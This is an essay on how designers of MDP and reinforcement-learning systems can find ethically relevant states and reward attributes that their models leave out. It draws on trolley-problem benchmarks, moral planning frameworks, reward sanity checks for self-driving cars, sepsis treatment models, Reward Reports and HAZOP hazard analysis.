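*MoralityGym* (Rosen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) presents 98 small environments based on the trolley problem, the thought experiment about whether to sacrifice one person to save several. In one, a robot is on its way to a goal while a trolley heads towards five people. If the robot does nothing, all five die. If it throws a switch, three people on another track die. If it pushes a bystander in front of the trolley, only the bystander dies. Two norms apply, "minimise harm" and "avoid personal harm", and whichever ranks higher receives 200 times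 the weight of the other.

When "avoid personal harm" is ranked first, throwing the switch scores 0.997 out of 1, doing nothing 0.995 and pushing 0.004. When "minimise harm" is ranked first, pushing scores 0.796, throwing the switch 0.403 and doing nothing 0.005. A designer who cares only about the number of deaths does not need to record how they happened, but the norm against personal harm cannot be applied without that information. The robot's default task reward, which is −1 per step, +100 for reaching the goal and −100 if the robot itself comes to harm, includes neither the number of deaths nor how they happened. A test run on that reward would therefore give no reason to keep the number of people on the track in the model's state.

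Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein (2021), in *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making*, worked out what a designer would have to specify for three moral theories. They keep the task and the ethics apart. The MDP describes only the task, and a moral principle $\rho$ says whether a policy is acceptable:

$$\max_{\pi} V^{\pi} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \rho(\pi)$$

Divine command theory holds that an act is wrong if a divine authority forbids it. To represent this, the designer lists forbidden states, and the policy must have zero probability of entering any of them. The theory of prima facie duties says that people have several basic duties that can conflict. The designer lists the duties, a penalty for neglecting each one in each state, and a limit on the expected total penalty. For virtue ethics, which asks what a person of good character would do, the designer supplies sequences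 of states and actions from a moral exemplar, and the policy may only do what the exemplar did in the same state. Svegliato and colleagues describe all three as simplifications.

They applied this to a simulated car that crosses a city. Its states record the location, road type, speed, and whether pedestrian traffic is light or heavy. The forbidden states are driving at high speed and driving at normal speed among heavy pedestrian traffic. The duty of careful operation covers the same two cases, while a duty of smooth operation penalizes driving slowly on an empty road. Some of the exemplars also avoid highways and crowded places such as the school.

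All of these rules refer to states already in the task model, and one of the factors, pedestrian traffic, is there only because somebody thought of the ethics in advance. The reward is travel time, which depends on distance and speed, and as the paper describes the model, pedestrian traffic affects neither. A designer who ran the abstraction tests on this reward would merge light and heavy traffic, and then none of the three theories could require the car to slow down only when many people are about.

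The method does show how much task value is lost when a distinction is added. Svegliato and colleagues define the "price of morality" as the largest loss of task value in any state compared with a policy free of moral constraints. Forbidding high speed led to a loss of between 15% and 20% on three routes. Also forbidding normal speed among heavy pedestrian traffic raised the loss to between 21% and 28%, and following exemplars who only drove cautiously gave the same figures. When the exemplars also avoided highways and crowded places, the loss was between 30% and 94%. The theories can therefore agree in practice, at least until one of them adds a new distinction.

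In a user study, seven experts in planning and robotics, who knew MDPs but had no background in ethics, each did two tasks in random order. They received a finished model of the city and a set of moral requirements. The car could never drive at high speed in heavy pedestrian traffic, and it could drive at high speed in light traffic, or at normal speed in heavy traffic, at most once on average. In one task the experts had to enforce these requirements by changing the reward function, and in the other by specifying duties, penalties and a tolerance.

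With duties, every expert produced a policy that met the requirements and was otherwise optimal. With rewards, most of the policies either broke the requirements or were slower than necessary. The experts took 24 minutes on average with duties and 45 with rewards. Seven people is a small sample, but the difference in errors is striking and fits how hard it generally is to predict what a change in rewards will do. However, the experts already had the right state factors and a written list of what was wrong, so the study tests how well people can implement a moral requirement that someone else has identified, not how well they notice that one is needed. Svegliato and colleagues touch on this in their ethics statement, suggesting that if a car's framework covers pedestrians but not wildlife, the owner's manual should say so.

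Their method applies one moral principle at a time, though they note that a designer could combine several. In *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues (2025) build moral disagreement into the model. Their multi-moral MDP replaces the reward function with a set of moral theories, a set of "moral considerations" and a ranking of the theories that allows ties. A consideration is a generalised reward that specifies what to record about each transition, how to combine this with probabilities, and which results are better. The record can be a number, such as utility, or a true-or-false value, such as whether anyone broke the law.

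Their example is Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin and could steal some from his neighbour Carla. His next delivery is two hours away. In each hour that he waits, he has a 60% chance of dying. If he steals the insulin, there is a 60% chance that both live, a 15% chance that only Hal dies, a 15% chance that only Carla dies, and a 10% chance that both die. With a utility of −10 for each death, stealing has an expected utility of

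$$0.15 \times (-10) + 0.15 \times (-10) + 0.1 \times (-20) = -5$$

Waiting leaves Hal a 16% chance of surviving both hours, so its expected utility is $0.84 \times (-10) = -8.4$. A utilitarian would steal, but an absolute rule against theft forbids it, however small the risk to Carla.

The two theories need different states. A utilitarian can merge "only Hal dies" with "only Carla dies", because each counts as −10. Under a theory based only on Carla's welfare, these states must stay separate. To apply the rule against theft, the model must record whether Hal stole, even though this doesn't affect the number of deaths.

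To choose between policies, the planner considers each possible outcome of each policy. It checks whether another policy did better according to some theory, and whether this was foreseeable. If so, the outcome counts against the policy in proportion to its probability, unless a higher-ranked theory favours the policy. Kolker and colleagues call the total for each policy its "non-acceptability", and the planner picks the policy with the lowest.

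Kolker and colleagues ran this on a larger version of the story, with ten-minute steps, a chance of arrest and the option of leaving money. When Hal's and Carla's welfare ranked equally, the planner chose theft, with a non-acceptability of 0.109. When Carla's ranked higher, it had Hal stay at home. Adding the rule against theft at equal rank did not change the choice but raised non-acceptability to 0.237. With a milder rule that permits theft with compensation, Hal left the larger sum and non-acceptability was 0.147. That run also ranked Carla's welfare below Hal's, so 0.237 and 0.147 are not strictly comparable. The milder rule can be applied only if the model records whether Hal left enough money. They recommend the method only for small problems, because they expect its running time and memory use to grow exponentially.

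A designer who doesn't know which moral theory is right could keep every factor that any theory under consideration needs. Walsh and colleagues use a similar rule when reusing what an agent has learned on some tasks in a new one. They keep a variable if it was relevant in any of the earlier tasks. This approach is cautious and produces large models. Walsh and colleagues warn that the kept variables may not be enough if there are few source tasks or the new task is unusual, and a short list of theories could presumably miss factors in the same way.

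### Borrowing models from specialists

Another way to decide what matters is to ask which variables specialists already use for the same decision. Rigley, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *ME*, propose taking reward functions for reinforcement learning from established mathematical models in the field where the system will work. In three simulated drone tasks on 20-by-20 grids, they compared these rewards with ones a programmer set by hand. Each task had five grids, and each grid had five hand-set reward functions and one from a model. Within each task, both kinds of reward used the same state features.

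In the disaster task, the drone chose a route for dropping aid. The modelled reward came from published formulas that use an area's GDP, size and population to predict deaths, people affected and damage costs. The hand-set rewards gave a bonus for reaching "hotspots". On four of the five grids, the drone relieved more total damage with the modelled reward than it did on average with the hand-set rewards, but some hand-set rewards did better than the modelled one.

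In the ecological task, the drone crossed a game reserve. The modelled reward used the Lotka–Volterra equations, a standard description of how predator and prey populations affect each other, and penalized the difference between the ecosystem with the drone and without it. The hand-set rewards penalized scaring animals away. With the modelled reward, the drone disturbed no wildlife on any grid, while the hand-set rewards led to significantly more disturbance.

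The healthcare task was to fly a defibrillator by drone to someone in cardiac arrest. The modelled reward used a formula for the chance of survival after $t$ minutes, $0.549\,t^{-0.584}$. By this formula, survival falls from 55% at one minute to 37% at two, but only from 15.2% at nine minutes to 14.3% at ten. A flat penalty per step doesn't reflect these differences, yet it did just as well. This isn't surprising, because with a single patient the best plan is to fly there as fast as possible, whatever the shape of the curve. The shape would probably matter if there were two patients and one drone.

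These results are weaker evidence than they look, because Rigley and colleagues measured success largely with the same models that supplied the rewards. An agent trained to maximise predicted survival ought to score well on it. They also acknowledge that one programmer wrote all the hand-set versions. The ecological result is the most interesting for a designer looking for missing distinctions, because the equations link each species to the others, whereas a penalty for frightened animals does not.

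A specialist model covers only what the specialists wanted to predict, so Rigley and colleagues seem to overstate their case when they argue that their approach avoids the need to spell out every moral scenario. The survival formula, for example, has no term for the privacy of people whom the drone films on its way. Such models also contain moral judgements. In the disaster formulas, predicted damage costs rise with GDP, so the value of property influences where the aid goes. Still, the inputs of an accepted model seem a good place to start looking for candidate factors.

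### Can anyone list what matters in advance?

Some philosophers would reject any list of ethically relevant distinctions. Jonathan Dancy, a moral particularist, holds that a feature that favours an action in one case can be irrelevant in another, or count against it. For example, a neighbourhood's backup generators are normally a reason to cut off its power first. But if the residents bought them because the plant kept cutting them off, the generators may be a reason to spare them this time.

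This is a serious problem for a designer who adds up a fixed penalty for each factor. It is less of a problem for MDPs themselves, because rewards can depend on the whole state. The designer can give generators one effect after repeated outages and the opposite effect otherwise, but the states then have to include both the generators and the history of outages.

Another reply is to use rules with exceptions. In *Acting for the Right Reasons*, Baum, Dargasz and colleagues (2024) label the states of an MDP with morally relevant facts and link each label to an obligation by a default rule, which holds unless a stronger rule defeats it. In their example, a robot delivers packages across a narrow bridge. If a person is on the bridge, the robot should wait, and if someone is drowning, it should rescue them. When both happen and the robot cannot meet both obligations, the rescue rule has priority.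 The robot then considers only actions that fit the remaining obligations. An order of priority handles cases where one reason outweighs another, but when a reason reverses, as in the generator example, the designer would need another label for the special circumstances.

A deeper version of the objection is that nobody can foresee all the features that might matter. *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* (2017) accepts that nobody can foresee all the relevant norms in any non-trivial human setting, and concludes that agents should be able to learn new ones from instructions. Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, built a prototype that does something similar in the bridge world. At first the robot has no rule about drowning people, so it carries on with its delivery. A "moral judge" then tells it what it should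 have done and why, and the robot adds the rule. The judge could be a group of stakeholders, but in the experiments it was a simple program.

This means the designer doesn't have to list every rule, but still has to list the facts. The model included the label "someone is drowning" before the robot had any rule about it. If the model had treated water with a person in it and empty water as the same state, the robot could not have linked the judge's correction to the drowning. Outside a simulation, the correction also comes only after somebody has drowned.

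Savage's small worlds raise the same difficulty even when no ethical question is involved. To know that a small world leaves out nothing important, one would have to compare it with the large world it came from, which nobody can write down. Savage admitted that he had no general criteria for choosing one.

The best reply is probably that designers need only a world slightly larger than their current model, not the large world. They can add one candidate distinction, solve both versions of the model, and keep the distinction if the policy improves by the standards of some theory they take seriously. This never shows that the model is complete, but it replaces an impossible question about everything that might matter with a manageable one about the next candidate. Designers still need a way to find good candidates.

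### Everyday choices and rare dilemmas

*The folly of trolleys* (Roff, 2018) argues that trolley problems, the focus of much of the public debate, are a poor source of ethically relevant scenarios for self-driving cars, which Roff expected to use POMDPs. In a trolley problem, someone makes one choice, knows exactly what will follow, and does something terrible either way. A self-driving car makes a long series of choices based on probabilities and rarely faces such a dilemma. An agent that learns by trial and error would also need many training runs on these dilemmas, and somebody would first have to tell it which answer is right, which philosophers disagree about.

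According to Roff, the important moral choices are which objectives engineers set and how they trade them off, for example between saving energy and keeping passengers comfortable. These choices affect every journey. She also considers effects beyond the single vehicle. If shops use self-driving cars to deliver groceries, people in well-off areas may gain most, while those in "food deserts", poor areas far from any supermarket, may benefit little.

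The philosopher Patrick Lin, whom Roff discusses, defends trolley cases as a way to isolate particular assumptions, such as whether numbers matter or whether killing is worse than letting die. This use is reasonable, and Rosen and colleagues use the cases similarly, to test whether learning algorithms can respect a ranking of norms. But a designer looking for missing factors starts without a list of what the agent should observe. Rosen and colleagues have already decided this for their environments, including how many individuals stand at each spot, whether they are human, animal or robot, and whether they have come to harm.

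In the power plant example, the difference is large. The closest case to a trolley problem is a shortage in which both neighbourhoods have homes with medical equipment. This happens in 4% of shortages, and choosing the right neighbourhood then saves 1, or an average of 0.04 per shortage. Noticing when only B has such homes, and cutting power to A instead, saves an average of 15.84 per shortage. These numbers are invented, and a real dilemma could have more at stake. But the options in a dilemma are by definition almost equally bad, which limits how much choosing the better one can help.

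Roff's example of food deserts also shows that a distinction can be relevant to one decision model and irrelevant to another. A car doesn't need the distance to the nearest supermarket to decide when to brake, but the software that decides where the company's cars go could include that distance as a state factor, with a reward attribute for how long people in each area wait.

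## What do checklists for rewards and states ask?

Designers looking for candidate distinctions can start from existing lists. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) offers a detailed list of eight "sanity checks" for reward functions. The checks are for reinforcement learning, so designers can apply them directly to MDPs. Most need only the reward function, not a trained agent.

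Knox and colleagues tried the checks on 19 papers about reinforcement learning for self-driving cars, including every one they could find from the leading robotics and machine learning venues. They examined ten of the papers closely, mostly by writing to the authors.

| Check | What the designer looks for | Result in the driving papers |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe reward shaping | Rewards for a way of driving instead of for its outcomes | 13 of 19 used reward shaping |
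| Mismatched preferences | Two outcomes that people rank one way and the reward function ranks the other | 7 of 9 assessable reward functions preferred a crash to staying parked |
| Undesired risk tolerance | The crash rate at which driving scores the same as staying parked | All 9 tolerated more crashes than a drunk teenager causes |
| Learnable loopholes | Bad behaviour in a trained agent that the reward encourages | One racing car always kept to the centre of the track |
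| Missing attributes | Outcomes people care about that the reward omits | No count |
| Redundant attributes | Two attributes that measure the same outcome | No count |
| Trial-and-error design | A reward tuned until the agent behaves well | All 8 teams that described their process |
| Incomplete description | Missing details of the reward, discount factor, time step or end of a trip | 9 of the 10 papers examined closely |

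Failing any of the first four checks shows a fault in the reward function, while failing one of the others is a warning that something may be wrong.

Reward shaping means giving extra reward for behaviour that usually leads to good outcomes, often so that the agent learns faster. The driving papers, for example, rewarded cars for passing other vehicles or penalized them for leaving the centre of the lane. One penalized every lane change, which would discourage a car from moving over to give an unpredictable pedestrian more room. Some shaping methods guarantee that the extra reward doesn't change which policies are best. Eight of the closely examined papers used shaping, and none discussed such a guarantee or kept the extra reward separate from the true one. This matters for ethics because the extra reward is based on a rule of thumb that works in ordinary situations but often fails in the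 scenarios a designer is looking for.

In trial-and-error design, the designer writes a reward function, trains an agent, watches it, and adjusts the reward until the behaviour looks right. Knox and colleagues object that the result may suit only the settings in which the designer tested it. They accept changing the reward when watching the agent has changed the designer's view of good performance. In ethical scenarios, I would also expect a designer who reacts only to visible misbehaviour to overlook harms that test runs don't show well, such as a passenger's fear, which is much harder to see in a driving simulator than a collision.

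### Comparing a crash with staying parked

The check on preferences is the easiest to work through by hand. The designer picks two courses of events that people would clearly rank and adds up the rewards in each course $\tau$ to get its total, $G(\tau)$. The reward function passes if the course that people consider worse gets the lower total. Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that never leaves its parking space. They assumed that any reasonable group of stakeholders would prefer the parked car.

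One of the reward functions they tested comes from the paper that introduced CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. The car earns 1 point for each metre it covers along the route and 0.05 for each km/h of speed it gains. It loses 0.00002 if a collision damages it completely, 2 if it ends up entirely on the sidewalk, and 2 if it ends up entirely in the opposite lane, with smaller losses for partial damage or overlap. Suppose the route is 1 km long and the car crashes at the halfway point, at 60 km/h and fully in the wrong lane. Its total is

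$$500 + 0.05 \times 60 - 0.00002 - 2 \approx 501$$

The parked car gets 0, so this reward function prefers the crash by a wide margin. A successful trip gets 1,003.

The obvious repair is a larger penalty for collisions. Any extra penalty above 501 puts the crash below staying parked. But a car faces a gamble between a crash and a successful trip, and the check on risk tolerance deals with this. The designer finds the probability of success, $p$, at which driving is worth exactly as much as staying parked:

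$$G(\tau_{\text{idle}}) = p\,G(\tau_{\text{success}}) + (1-p)\,G(\tau_{\text{crash}})$$

Suppose the designer adds a penalty of 1,000 (an invented figure), so that a crash totals −499. Solving the equation gives $p \approx 0.33$, or about one successful trip for every two crashes. Since each crash comes after half a kilometre, the reward function scores driving with one collision per kilometre the same as staying parked. The penalty would have to be about 100 million for driving to outscore parking only when the car travels at least 100,000 km per collision. A designer who stopped after the preference check would have corrected the ranking but left the reward function dangerous.

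The published reward functions had the same problem. Only two of the nine ranked the crash below the parked car. Under one of these, written for crossing intersections with a blocked view, a collision every 0.11 km was acceptable, and under the other, one about every kilometre was. Knox and colleagues estimate that even under the stricter one, a driver who crashes 2,000 times as often as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old would be acceptable. One of the other seven was written for a racing game, and they rightly say that it shouldn't be held to the standards of a real road.

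Designers have a practical reason to keep crash penalties small: an agent that has just started to learn crashes constantly, and if the penalty is large it may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues reply that the designer can keep the proper penalty in the true reward function and train with a smaller one at first, raising it as the agent improves. Their review does not test this approach, and they list it as future research.

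The power plant model also fails the check on preferences. Suppose only neighbourhood B has homes with medical equipment. The original rewards are −9 for cutting off B and −10 for cutting off A, so they favour cutting off B, although nearly everyone would rather the plant cut off A. A designer can also compare two evenings on which the plant cuts off B, one with patients there and one without. People think the first is much worse, but the model gives both −9, and a tie like this also fails the check.

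Although Knox and colleagues propose the check for rewards, its second comparison can also expose merged states, because the designer describes the evenings in ordinary words, which can include facts that the states leave out. But someone still has to think of an evening with patients in B, which is less obvious than a crash.

### Outcomes that the reward leaves out

Of the eight checks, the one for missing attributes is most closely related to omitted scenarios. A car rewarded only for progress, for example, may accelerate and brake so sharply that its passengers feel ill.

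Knox and colleagues suggest that designers of driving systems compare their reward functions with a list of eight attributes that may matter: progress, time, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience, and effects on the world outside the car. The last attribute includes pollution and effects on pedestrians, cyclists, people in other cars, and the government that maintains the roads. The list is specific to driving, so a designer of a power plant would have to write a new one.

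Official performance measures are a limited source of attributes. California, for example, requires companies to report how far their test cars travel between disengagements, when the system switches off or a safety driver takes over. Knox and colleagues find that this measure and similar ones each cover only two of the eight attributes.

After naming an attribute, a designer must still decide how to measure it. If progress is measured as the share of the route covered, a service that always drops passengers halfway scores the same as one that cancels half its trips and completes the rest. Most passengers would prefer the second service. Knox and colleagues also imagine a passenger on the way to a drug store, who might want a snack or might urgently need medication. The harm of stopping short is very different in the two cases, but a model without a factor for urgency treats them the same.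 They suggest that passengers could choose to tell the car when a trip is especially important. Thinking hard about one reward attribute can therefore reveal a missing state factor.

A more recent survey suggests that the omissions have continued. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, sorted the terms of published driving rewards into safety, progress, comfort and traffic rules. Nine of the papers they reviewed left out comfort, and the papers consistently omitted fuel efficiency and cost. The simplest safety term was a fixed penalty for any collision, which is the same for a low-speed bump as for hitting a pedestrian at high speed. None of the papers adjusted the reward to the driving context.

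Abouelazm and colleagues found no framework for validating reward functions other than the eight checks. But they doubt that people can carry out these checks, such as whether a reward function unintentionally encourages bad behaviour, by hand in a domain as complex as driving. They would like to automate such checks, perhaps starting with programs that generate dangerous traffic situations.

The objection seems right about loopholes, since there are far too many possible behaviours to go through. It applies less to comparing a crash with a parked car, which takes a few lines of arithmetic and still exposed flaws in seven published reward functions. Automation would also solve only part of the problem, because a program that searches for dangerous situations needs a definition of danger. If that definition contains only collisions, the program will miss the case of the passenger who needed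 medication.

### Asking what the experts can see

The eight checks are about rewards and contain no separate check on the states. Medicine has a short list that does. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2019), in *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare*, give three questions for anyone reading a study in which an algorithm learns how to treat patients from hospital records:

- Does the model have access to all the variables that influence decisions?
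- How much of the data really bears on the proposed policy?
- Will the system behave as intended when people use it?

Their running example is sepsis, a severe infection in which organs begin to fail. Doctors treat it with intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). The sickest patients may get fluids earlier than others and still do worse. If the model's states don't record how sick a patient is, the algorithm may treat early fluids as harmful.

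The question about data matters because researchers usually judge a new policy by the patients whose treatment happened to match its recommendations. In one sepsis study with 3,855 patients, this left the equivalent of a few dozen patients for judging the policy. On the third question, Gottesman and colleagues warn about rewards that are too simple. An agent rewarded only for reaching blood pressure targets may give excessive doses of vasopressors and cause long-term harm.

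An experiment in a longer companion paper, *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018), shows how much a learned policy can depend on how the states are defined. The researchers sorted sepsis patients' current measurements into 100 clusters and treated each cluster as a state. The algorithm then learned which of 25 dose combinations to give in each state. When they repeated the clustering from different random starting points, the new policies agreed with the original one on only 26% of treatment choices. With 200 clusters, agreement fell to 14%. Only the clustering had changed, while the patients and rewards stayed the same. Some of the disagreement may be between treatments with almost equal estimated values, but a patient's treatment should not depend on the random start of a clustering program.

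The same paper also warns against giving an agent too few actions. One agent that could only decide when to put a patient on a ventilator did so noticeably more often than doctors. It had learned to recognise patients who needed more care but had no other way to provide it. When the researchers added fluids and vasopressors to its options, the overuse disappeared.

No statistical test can show that a model includes every variable that affects both treatment and outcome. Gottesman and colleagues therefore recommend asking clinicians whether the final list of states is missing anything important. Sometimes they will name a variable that nobody records. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Sepsis* gives the example of fluid that patients lose in ways no one can measure, such as through the skin. Since the electronic record doesn't contain this loss, a model may recommend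 more fluid even when the doctor can see that the patient already has too much.

Designers outside medicine could ask the same question about what experienced people look at when they make a decision. The answers will include ethical considerations that experts already act on. Doctors take account of a patient's refusal of aggressive treatment, for example, so they would probably mention it. The question is much less likely to reveal something that the experts overlook. If the plant's operators have never asked where the ventilators are, they won't mention that factor in interviews.

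### How later medical work used these questions

In *ABC'S of AI*, Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026) wrote a checklist for clinicians and applied it to OVISS, a model by Kalimouttou and colleagues (2025) for deciding when to start the drug vasopressin in septic shock. OVISS described each patient by 14 current measurements, which left out recent trends, earlier treatment, and whether the patient had received the right antibiotics in time. Murray and colleagues worry that these omissions could lead to "state aliasing", their term for the effect of merged states.

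They also criticise the rewards, which included −20 for a death and +1 for a reduction in the dose of another drug, norepinephrine. Small rewards can add up over a hospital stay. If one ignores discounting and the other reward terms, a patient who dies after 21 dose reductions scores +1, which is more than a patient who survives without any reductions scores. A designer could have found this problem with the check on preferences. The checklist has an item for ethical design, but there Murray and colleagues mainly discuss bias between groups of patients and refer readers elsewhere for a full ethical review.

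Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, turned a list of harms into penalties in a model's reward. They worked on the AI Clinician, an earlier model that recommends doses of fluids and vasopressors for sepsis. They used expert opinion and the medical literature to define four hazardous scenarios in which a patient gets too little or too much of these treatments, such as the maximum dose of vasopressors when blood pressure is already high. They then subtracted 30 points from the reward for every decision that matched a scenario, and retrained the model.

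Doctors had made one of the hazardous choices at 21,489 of the 984,269 decision points in the data. The original model recommended one at 20,079 of these decision points and the retrained model at 18,929, which is 12% fewer than the doctors. The improvement is modest, and Festor and colleagues arrived at the 30 points by trial and error, but the result shows that a designer can get from a written scenario to a changed policy in a few steps.

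Some of the four scenarios probably combine cases that should be separate. Festor and colleagues note that some patients, such as those with a brain injury, may need high blood pressure. They also found that doctors who left low blood pressure untreated tended to do so in less ill patients, and suggest this may have been deliberate. A penalty that ignores these differences can push the policy away from good treatment.

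Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, puts the justification of states, actions and rewards before any other evidence about a medical policy. Designers should document who chose the objective, whose outcomes count, and which safety rules nobody may break. Zhao argues that designers should not represent these rules only as large penalties, because the optimiser can accept a penalty in exchange for higher rewards elsewhere. If small changes to the reward lead to very different policies, Zhao would conclude that the specification has a problem. Testing for this takes little effort and needs no list of scenarios, but it can only show that the existing rewards are fragile.

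### Reward Reports, field by field

In a Reward Report, designers record and justify their choices about both states and rewards. Gilbert and colleagues' template has six sections. The right-hand column of this table shows invented entries for the power plant.

| Section | What the designers fill in | Possible entry for the plant |
|---|---|---|
| System details | Who runs the system, when its reward function is in force, whom to contact, where to read more | The utility's name and an address for complaints |
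| Optimization intent | The goal, the metrics in the reward, "oversight metrics" kept outside it, known failures in the field | Cost and total outages in the reward; outages per neighbourhood outside it |
| Institutional interface | Whose role the system takes over, who has a stake in it, what explanations it gives, how people can contest a decision | It replaces a human dispatcher; residents can appeal |
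| Implementation | How the designers chose and measured rewards, states and actions; the algorithm, data, limitations and engineering tricks | No factor for medical equipment, because no register exists |
| Evaluation | Tests before deployment, how far to trust them, the standards to meet | Simulated shortages, with and without a factor for backup generators |
| System maintenance | When to revisit the report, what triggers an earlier review, a log of changes | Once a year, and after any outage that injures someone |

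Several of these fields could reveal an omitted scenario. The most promising may be the one about whose role the system takes over. A human dispatcher might have phoned the hospital before cutting a line, even though no job description mentioned it. If designers ask what that person did beyond the formal task, they may learn about considerations they would miss by looking at the task alone.

Oversight metrics are useful when designers suspect that something matters but don't know how to weigh it. For example, they can track outages per neighbourhood without assigning fairness a value in the reward function, and review the design if the figures diverge. The template also has space for dynamics that the designers left out of the model, and for differences between what they expected and what happened. In later versions of the report, the plant's designers might record there that families with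 ventilators had started to move away.

Before deployment, however, designers can leave patients out of the list of stakeholders as easily as out of the states. After deployment, the update triggers work only if the utility learns of the harm. If a patient dies at home during an outage and nobody connects the two events, nothing prompts a review. Gilbert and colleagues accept that spelling out every possible specification in advance is unrealistic, so they want designers to keep revising the report.

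They illustrate the template with several systems, including BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released in 2022 and planned to improve with user feedback. In the report on BlenderBot 3, they asked, among other things, which outputs would lead Meta to take the chatbot offline and who could veto its public operation. Examples like this show that people can fill in the template, but not that teams who fill it in notice more than teams who don't.

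Gilbert and colleagues note in their earlier white paper that defining the states and observations also determines whether people and their behaviour are part of the system, which affects privacy. Designers could easily miss this when they extend a model. For example, to spare homes with ventilators, the plant needs a register of seriously ill people and their addresses. A designer who adds that factor should ask whether the register creates a new harm, and whether a coarser factor, such as a yes or no for each neighbourhood, would be enough.

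### Will people just tick the boxes?

A designer can answer "Are any attributes missing?" with "no" and move on. The people, the organisation and the wording of the question all affect how likely this is.

The wording of a check may make it harder to answer carelessly. It is hard to compare a crash with a parked car without calculating the total reward for each, and the totals can embarrass the person who wrote the reward function. A yes-or-no question such as "Have you considered all stakeholders?" is easy for a hurried team to answer without much thought. A designer could replace it with a request for two situations that the model can't tell apart but that some stakeholder would rank differently. A team could also require a written reason for each item that a designer leaves out, and have someone outside the project read it.

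## What can hazard lists and guide words uncover?

In 1963, a team at the British company ICI spent three days a week for four months reviewing the design of a new phenol plant, asking how each part might depart from what its designers intended. Their method became the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, which is now routine in the process industry. Chemical engineers developed it for pipes and vessels, so designers of decision models can use it only by analogy. Robotics researchers have already adapted it, first to look for possible accidents and more recently for ethical hazards.

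### How a HAZOP study works

The team first divides the plant into nodes, which are sections small enough to have one clear purpose, such as the pipeline between two vessels. The NSW Department of Planning's *HAZOP Guidelines* (2011), written for hazardous sites in New South Wales, set out the next steps. The process designer explains what the line is for and how it should operate. The chair then goes through a list of guide words. Combined with a property of the line, such as flow or temperature, each guide word names a deviation, for example MORE FLOW. The team discusses each deviation in turn:

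1. Is it possible, and what could cause it?
2. Would it be hazardous, or stop the plant working efficiently?
3. Would the operator know about it?
4. What change would prevent it, make it less likely or protect against the consequences?
5. Is the change worth its cost, and who is responsible for making it?

Suppose the line fills a tank. A valve could stick open and make the tank overflow, but an alarm would warn the operator. The secretary records the deviation, its causes and consequences, the existing safeguards and any action the team agrees on. If the solution isn't obvious, the team leaves it for later, because the meeting is for finding problems. After examining the last line, the team reviews the drawing as a whole with another set of guide words.

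The first four questions correspond roughly to the parts of an MDP. The transition function represents whether a deviation can happen, and the rewards represent whether it does harm. Preventing it may require a new action. Asking whether the operator would know about the deviation is most useful for finding missing state factors, because an agent cannot respond to a deviation that its states don't record. When a HAZOP team finds that the operator wouldn't know, it specifies a way to detect the deviation.

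A HAZOP team typically has five to eight members. For a new chemical plant, the NSW Department of Planning suggests an independent chair with HAZOP experience, the design, process, electrical and instrument engineers, and the future operations manager. Someone on the team must have the authority to approve expensive changes. Sessions should last no more than half a day if possible, because the work becomes tedious, and a medium-sized plant can take about 40 sessions. The suggested team includes no local residents. That may not matter much for a study of pipes, but a team like this would have to guess how a power cut affects the people who experience it.

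The department also recommends recording safeguards that need no further action, so that nobody later removes one without knowing what it was for. Likewise, an engineer who wants a decision model's planner to run faster may delete the factor for backup generators if nobody wrote down why it was there.

### Guide words for a robot's states

In *Hazard analysis of human-robot interactions with HAZOP-UML*, Guiochet (2016) applied guide words to three kinds of software diagram. The first describes tasks and the conditions that must hold before, during and after them. The second shows the messages and physical contacts between person and robot, and the third shows the robot's operating modes and the transitions between them. The method is for robots in general, not for MDPs, but these conditions and modes are similar to state factors.

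One of the robots was a motorised walker that helps elderly patients stand up. That task has nine conditions, for example that the robot is in front of the patient and that the patient holds both handles. Applying six guide words to each condition gives 54 possible deviations. Applying NO to "the robot is in front of the patient" gives a scenario in which the patient tries to stand while the robot is out of position, and the patient may fall.

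AS WELL AS is probably the best of the six for finding merged states. Guiochet interprets it to mean that the robot evaluates the condition correctly but other, unexpected conditions are also true. For example, the patient is sitting down, as the task requires, but may also be dizzy. In a project on an industrial robot, the analyst found a meaningful interpretation for 23 of the 41 deviations based on AS WELL AS, compared with 3 of the 39 based on LATE.

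In each of three projects, a single analyst considered between about 1,000 and 2,500 deviations in the tasks and messages in less than half a month of working time. For the walker, an earlier workshop without guide words had found 6 hazards. The guide words led to those 6 and another 10, including that the robot could get in the way of medical staff during an emergency.

The diagram of the walker's operating modes, which looks most like the states and transitions of an MDP, revealed no hazards beyond those found with the other diagrams. Its nine states described only the robot, while most of the hazards involved the patient. This suggests that designers should apply guide words to a plain description of the task, preferably before they settle on a state space. Guiochet warns that the method can still miss conditions the diagrams leave out, such as poor lighting.

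Systems that learn may also need new guide words. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022) says that most existing ones will probably carry over but are unproven for machine learning. No published study appears to apply guide words to the states and rewards of an MDP.

### A standard list of ethical hazards

A HAZOP team looks for departures from the designer's intention, but a system can do ethical harm while working as intended. For example, the power plant can cut off neighbourhood B in every shortage without any malfunction. To notice such a problem, a team needs some idea of which harms to look for.

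The British Standards Institution's *Robots and robotic devices* (2016), a standard usually known as BS 8611, offers such a list for robots. It defines an ethical harm as anything likely to damage people's mental well-being, society or the environment. An ethical hazard is a potential source of such harm, and an ethical risk is the probability of the harm, given how often and how severely people are exposed to the hazard. The designer of an MDP has to treat frequency and severity separately, because the transition function determines how often people are exposed and the reward function determines how bad the exposure is.

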